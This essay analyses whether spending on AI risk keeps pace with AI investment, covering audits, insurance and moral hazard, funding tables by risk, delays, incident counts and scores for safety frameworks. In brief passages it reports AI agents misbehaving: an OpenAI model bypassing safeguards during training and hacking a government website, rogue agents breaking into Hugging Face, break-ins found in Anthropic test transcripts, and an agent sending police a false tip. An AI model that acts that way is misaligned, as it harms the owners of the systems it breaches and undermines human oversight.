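Worries about leaked commercial secrets, delayed releases or embarrassing findings probably discourage developers from buying audits more than the price does. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors could also hold audits back. If ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, the whole market would be worth $10 million, about the same as CAISI's budget, and would support only a few specialist organisations.

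The audit's level determines how much it changes a developer's incentives. Tsoy's results on regulation assume that audits perfectly enforce the required level of safety. A level 1 audit is much weaker, because a developer that hides a problem has a good chance of passing. A compliance audit can also pass a company that follows a weak policy.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the model's behavior. Illinois's yearly audit is suited only to the periodic reviews.

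### When insurance would help

Insurance could make firms more or less careful. Suppose the law requires the firm worth $2.5 billion, which faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, to insure the full amount. If the insurer can see what the firm spends on tools, a fair premium falls from $100 million with no precautions to $10 million if the firm spends $23 million on tools. The firm will spend the $23 million, just as it would if it bore all the harm itself.

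If the insurer can't see the firm's spending, it has to charge the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm has no reason to spend anything. Expected harm rises to $100 million, from $40 million without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

The result therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe and reward care. Trout lists the usual methods, including deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, safety conditions, and refusing claims from customers who break those conditions. All except deductibles require evidence about the customer, which gives firms a reason to buy governance software, monitoring and audits. An audit that relies mostly on the company's own statements gives an insurer little basis for a discount.

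Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because firms are most likely to underestimate these and least able to pay for them. Insurance adds little for small product faults, because customers already punish the seller. It also does little about harms that nobody can trace or sue over, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice, because the insurer never receives a claim.

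There are good reasons to doubt that insurance will make AI safer. Trout cites critics who describe insurers underpricing risks to win customers, encouraging box-ticking, or helping clients hide information from courts. Insurers also have almost no record of catastrophic AI losses on which to base prices. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concedes that the market won't produce the right kind of cover on its own. He proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it owned alone, because the risk would stay with the developer.

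The market in 2026 offers little of this. In late 2025 several US insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist cover exists. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies cover ordinary faults in a business's tools, where Trout expects insurance to reduce harm least. Public figures on how much AI cover firms have bought are hard to find.

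Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for AI exclusions quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Until then, a large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own AI accidents, so it has more reason to buy tools that prevent them. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a serious accident has little more reason to buy them than before, and its victims no longer have an insurer to claim from.

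## Whether the spending keeps pace with the risks

Nobody keeps accounts that compare spending on AI risk as a whole with losses, the way an insurer compares premiums with claims, because much of the harm goes unrecorded and the worst of it may never happen. Analysts can instead test the spending in five indirect ways. They can compare it with AI investment, compare how fast the two are growing, see which risks get the money, measure how long it takes to arrive, and look for a fall in harm. Each test can make the spending look more or less adequate than it is.

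### Risk spending beside AI investment

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that known investments in resilience were small relative to overall AI investment. Their examples of resilience funding included Anthropic's $10 million for research on AI's economic impact. For comparison, they cited $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, with pledges of $500 billion over four years.

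Newer figures are larger, partly because they cover more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports $725 billion in planned capital spending by the four companies, much of it on data centres.

No reliable total exists for spending on AI risks, but a rough sum comes to about $5.6 billion. It adds Gartner's 2026 forecast for securing AI, Coefficient Giving's expected commitments on AI and biosecurity, everything the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months, the UK's October security pledges and CAISI's budget. The sum mixes forecasts with pledges and single-year figures with multi-year ones, and it includes community grants and ordinary public health. Even with those included, it is under 0.8% of the four companies'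 planned capital spending. It leaves out what AI developers spend on the safety of their own models, which could be larger than any item in it.

The ratio of safety spending to AI spending is a poor guide to whether safety spending is enough, because the cost of safety work need not grow in proportion to AI spending. A test suite that costs $10 million to build is 0.1% of a $10 billion training programme and 0.05% of a $20 billion one. A more capable model may need harder tests, but they won't necessarily cost twice as much. The ratio would also fall if chips doubled in price, even though that would make nobody less safe.

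Some safety costs grow with use, but they are counted as part of the investment figure. If monitors used 2% of the computing power that the $725 billion buys, they would account for $14.5 billion. That is about five times Gartner's forecast for securing AI, and no estimate of risk spending would include it. Spending on general-purpose AI can also reduce risk. Mozilla used a general-purpose model to remove flaws from its browser, so part of what Anthropic spent on training that model reduced risk.

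Another $5.6 billion would equal less than three days of the four companies' planned capital spending, so the industry can't plausibly claim that it lacks the money.

Governments have a mixed record. Britain's October package gave AISI an extra £120 million and, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), the same amount to the Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies. The United States pledged 500 times CAISI's annual budget to AI in scientific research, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), though the pledge may cover several years.

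### The call for a third of research budgets

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a fixed ratio in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The proposal covers research budgets but not data centres, so a company spending $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on construction would need to put about $3.3 billion toward safety and ethical use.

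One objection is that nobody can say what counts as safety spending. A company could reach a one-third share by relabelling the training that makes its model follow instructions. Outsiders have tried to use publications to measure how much of companies' research is on safety, but they could not even determine which company does the most.

The figure of one third of the research budget also has no derivation. In the model of a firm choosing how much to spend on prevention, the best amount depends on the expected harm and how well the tools work, not on the size of that budget. A third could be far too much for a company that makes a narrow medical model, and too little for one whose agents can break into other companies' systems.

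Critics can also point to a shortage of qualified people. If the number of competent safety researchers grows by a quarter a year and funding triples, much of the extra money will go to higher salaries or weaker projects. CAISI's trouble in hiring suggests that qualified people are scarce, at least at government pay.

The argument for a minimum spending rule is that even a crude minimum is easier to enforce than a promise to do enough. OpenAI promised 20% of a fixed amount of computing power to one team, and people familiar with its work said the team never received that share. A rule with an agreed definition and an auditor might have exposed the shortfall sooner. The argument works better for computing power, which companies already meter, than for salaries and other spending. Requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety would prevent some relabelling of other work as safety,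 but the percentage would still need to be justified.

### Growth

Growth rates show only whether spending is gaining or losing ground, so using them avoids having to decide how much spending is right. The last column converts each rate into a doubling time.

| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 to 2026, planned | +77% | 15 months |
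| Worldwide spending on securing AI | 2026 to 2027, forecast | +68.7% | 16 months |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2025 to 2026, expected | At least +185% | 8 months or less |
| CAISI's allocation | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | None | Never |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Estimate of May 2026 | About sevenfold a year | 4.2 months |

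The last row comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It uses METR's time-horizon method, so it measures general software work and is only a proxy for skill at cyberattacks. On AISI's own cyber tasks, recent models exceeded the earlier trend.

These rows cover different years. Gartner's forecast for 2028 implies slower growth of about 61%, so growth in the market for securing AI may be slowing by the time it can be compared with data-centre spending in the same year. Percentages also make growth in small markets look large. Gartner's 68.7% is an extra $1.9 billion, while the 77% is an extra $315 billion.

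A larger problem is that money and task length are measured in different units. A model that can finish an eight-hour task might be hardly more dangerous than one that can finish a four-hour task, or it might be the first that can complete an attack without help. Defenders buy the same models, so a fixed budget for scanning software buys better scanning each year. A budget that doubles every 16 months could therefore keep up with capabilities that double every four months, if most of it goes to AI models.

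CAISI's budget must go mostly to staff, whose cost doesn't fall. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) confirmed in November that the agency still had $10 million a year, and put that at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. At recent exchange rates, that implies about £60 million a year for AISI, which matches its 2025 settlement spread over four years. That figure leaves out October's extra money, so the gap is likely to widen.

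Funding for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, rose by $392 million in fiscal 2026, or about 27%, while CAISI's allocation stayed the same, according to Federal Budget IQ. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that senators warned in November that AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting unknown software flaws at banks. Yet their bill would also hold the Treasury Department's cybersecurity account flat, at its 2026 level of $59 million.

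### Which risks get the money

The table lists, for each main risk, the sums that each group of payers has announced or is expected to spend. The sums are at different stages and cover different periods, so a row's total gives only a rough idea of scale. "No figure" means no separate sum is public.

| Risk | Governments | Investors and security companies | AI developers | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
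| Cyberattacks | UK: £130m pledged. US: $29.5m in DARPA prizes | $700m raised by Dream, Tenex and Armadin | OpenAI: $1bn in subsidised access and support. Anthropic: up to $104m, mostly credits | A share of the OpenAI Foundation's $130m |
| Agents that leak data or misuse access | UK: £40m pledged | $458m raised by Zenity, Oasis, Onyx and Neo, and over $3bn in purchases | No figure | No figure |
| Dangerous abilities and loss of control | UK: £240m settlement and £120m pledged. US: $10m a year | Under $300m raised by Goodfire, Irregular and Promptfoo | No figure for internal work. OpenAI: £5.6m to the Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving: over $1bn expected in 2026 |
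| Engineered pathogens | UK: £165m pledged | No large deal | OpenAI and Anthropic: up to £200m in credits and access | Coefficient Giving: over $150m. A share of the OpenAI Foundation's $130m |
| Forged media and fraud | No figure | Voice-clone detection for banks, no figure | Microsoft and OpenAI: $2m fund | No figure |
| Dependence on chatbots, and harm to young people | No figure | No large deal | No figure | A share of the OpenAI Foundation's $130m |
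| Lost jobs | UK: £23m over three years | No large deal | Anthropic: $10m for research | A separate OpenAI Foundation programme, no figure |

Cybersecurity and agent security attract many funders. All four groups in the table pay for cyber defence, and the sums in that row total about $2 billion. Funders have set aside $2 million specifically for research on forged media and related topics. The real difference must be much smaller than a thousandfold, because platforms build their own detectors and banks buy others. But no payer in the table has made forged media a priority.

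Investors are backing tools that suit the customers who pay for them. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection, according to IANS's *Global market for securing AI likely to reach $4.8 billion in 2027*. Most of the start-ups that larger companies bought in 2026 sell tools that control agents' access and credentials.

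Even areas that attract a lot of funding can have gaps. Most of the cyber money pays for finding flaws, and much less pays maintainers to fix them or helps hospitals install the fixes. Biology has a similar imbalance. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Neither would stop a careless supplier from shipping dangerous DNA. The lab is also meant to help with natural outbreaks, so only part of its money counts as spending on AI risk. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, which is an argument for spending more on prevention.

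An empty row may be justified, since the risk may be small or may need a law instead of a tool. A developer could make a companion app less addictive by changing its design, which would reduce revenue somewhat but wouldn't require buying anything. The case for moving money into neglected areas rests on diminishing returns. Under the earlier formula, each extra $1 million removes about 9.5% of the remaining harm. If one risk would cause $1 billion of harm with no spending and has already received $30 million, while another would cause $100 million and has received nothing, then another $1 million would prevent about $4.7 million of harm from the larger risk and $9.5 million from the smaller one.

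To use this method, funders would need to estimate the harm and how well the tools work for every row of the table. Nobody has published a full set of these estimates, and there is little evidence for either. The table can therefore show where money is missing, but not how much to spend on each risk.

### Delay

Money that arrives late may pay for protection against the previous generation of models. Each case below gives the time from a warning to a funding decision and, separately, the time it took to produce a working tool.

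| Case | Warning | Money | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents, UK | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026 | £40m pledged on 28 October, about 3½ months later | None announced |
| Rogue agents, US | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026 | No increase for CAISI by mid-November, nearly 4 months later | None |
| AI help with pathogens, UK | Developers added safeguards during 2025 because they couldn't rule out the danger | £100m pledged on 24 October 2026, 10 to 22 months later | None announced |
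| PHP flaws | PHP's security team knew of the problem by 2024 | OpenAI had paid for an audit by August 2026, at least 20 months later | Fix released on 21 October 2026, about 2 months after the audit |
| Measuring long tasks | METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks were too short | No separate sum | Results from new tasks on 20 November, about 6 months later |

The British government moved fairly quickly by government standards, but it only made a pledge. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that few details of the lab's remit or operations had emerged. The American delay came despite attention in Congress. FedScoop reports that the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Obernolte told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was.

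Earlier projects suggest how long the second stage takes. AISI released Inspect 13 months after its predecessor received its first £100 million. DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and held the final two years later. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.2 months, then by the time a 13-month project delivers its tool, models will complete tasks about eight times as long as when work began. Even METR, which already had the staff and the method, needed about six months to publish results from harder tasks, and at that rate task lengths would nearly triple in six months.

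Model credits take effect much faster because the product already exists. Project Glasswing's partners were finding large numbers of flaws within four months of its launch. Recipients still have to fix the flaws, and credits speed up that work much less.

The measured delay depends heavily on which warning is used as the starting point. The Straits Times reported Britain's package two days after governments and companies took websites offline because of the PHP flaws, but officials can't have designed its six programmes in two days. The agent unit came almost three years after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments had already discussed losing control of advanced AI.

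A shorter delay isn't always better. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. The senators who worried about banks chose to wait, asking the Treasury for a briefing within 180 days of their bill becoming law. If the bill became law on 11 December, when the government's stopgap funding expires, the briefing could come as late as June 2027, and the first regular budget it could influence would start that October.

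### Counting incidents

Falling harm would be the best evidence that spending works. The most widely cited count comes from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public collection of reported harms and near misses. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index.

The database relies on reports that people submit, mostly from the news, and editors decide what to include. Its count therefore depends on what journalists cover as well as on how much harm occurs. If the true number of incidents had stayed the same while the share that reached the press rose from 10% to 16%, the count would have risen by 60%. Use of AI also grew, so the risk per use could have fallen even if incidents really did increase.

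Incidents also differ widely in severity. An AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, the Associated Press reported. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times. A simple tally would count each as one incident. It could count OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations as one incident or as more than 100.

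Companies can also fail to notice their own incidents. Anthropic found three of its break-ins only when it scanned about 141,000 old transcripts, so public counts did not include them before then.

Better oversight will increase the number of reported incidents for a while. Illinois's reporting duties start in January 2027, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office. A rise in 2027 could be due only to companies following these rules.

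Incident rates would be more useful than counts alone. A scan by Anthropic found about two break-ins per 100,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. If developers repeated the same scan every year and published the results, outsiders could see whether new containment measures were working. The rate would still cover only behaviour that the scan can detect.

### What developers have committed to do

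Another way to judge results is by the precautions companies say they will take. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the documents in which 12 developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each company's score on each criterion with supporting quotations and reasons.

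Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
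| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The largest gap is in governance, where improvements are cheap compared with research. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A risk officer and a small audit team might cost a few million dollars a year, so a shortage of money can't explain why billion-dollar companies lack them.

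Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, call the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and found that companies typically describe research they hope to do instead of precautions they will take. To fill that gap, companies need methods that nobody has yet shown to work, such as a reliable way to demonstrate that a capable model isn't trying to evade its overseers, so buying existing products won't be enough.

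Nearly all the frameworks shared two other weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some measure their risk against competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

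The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and some of the scoring is a matter of judgement. Low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules. The results describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

California's law could make large developers' frameworks less informative, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A company can reduce that risk by writing that it "may consider" pausing training instead of promising to pause at a stated threshold. Lawyers will have a reason to recommend such vague wording unless regulators also set a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

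### The case that spending is catching up

Optimists can point to how quickly funding has grown from almost nothing. The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025 and approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to nearly triple, and AISI's funding settlement grew by half. Companies that use agents now have dozens of products to choose from.

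Their best argument, though, is that risk tools run on the technology they guard against, so every improvement in general-purpose models makes further spending on defence more effective. Anthropic's agents, at about $4 an hour, devised better repairs for faulty models than human experts did. Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws after moving to a newer model. On this view, the $725 billion counts partly as safety spending, and comparing it with a few billion dollars of risk spending is misleading.

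Some slow human steps are also speeding up. The UK government cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. If other large organisations do the same, defenders could gain the advantage even though attackers have better tools. Rules that start in 2027, such as Illinois's reporting duties and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, will also create demand that doesn't depend on a recent scandal.

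The case is convincing for frequent, countable harms that fall on organisations able to pay. Its weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from software repair, where a test shows whether the fix worked.

### The case that it is falling behind

Pessimists argue that money is going to the parts of the problem that money can easily solve, while people, access to unreleased models, and the authority to stop a dangerous experiment are in short supply. Scanners, for example, find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. OpenAI had more money than any evaluator and weeks of warnings about its agents, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened.

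Tripling CAISI's budget would not tell the public more about the AI models it uses unless the agency resumed publishing its safety findings. According to the Associated Press, the agency, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the news agency. Supporters think this could bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more funding, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its results.

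Private evaluators don't fill the gap, because developers can limit their access or stop using them. Testing methods also lag behind the risks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Checking only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

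The argument is strongest for disasters that may happen only once. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues point out that this method may fail for AI, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve before anyone has built adequate safeguards. Incident counts would look reassuring until the disaster, and buyers wouldn't demand protection from something that had never happened. Developers would also have a weak commercial incentive to prevent it, because they would bear only part of the damage.

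If the missing piece is research on controlling capable models, much of Coefficient's and AISI's money is going to it, and the research may simply need time. Coefficient's commitments are growing faster than the four companies' planned capital spending, although AISI's settlement, which grew by half, is not. Whether the research will have enough time depends on how fast models improve, and nobody can be sure the current trend will continue. Grants that Coefficient committed in 2026 will probably pay for work until 2028 or 2029. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, models at the end of 2028 would handle tasks about 50 times as long as those of December 2026.
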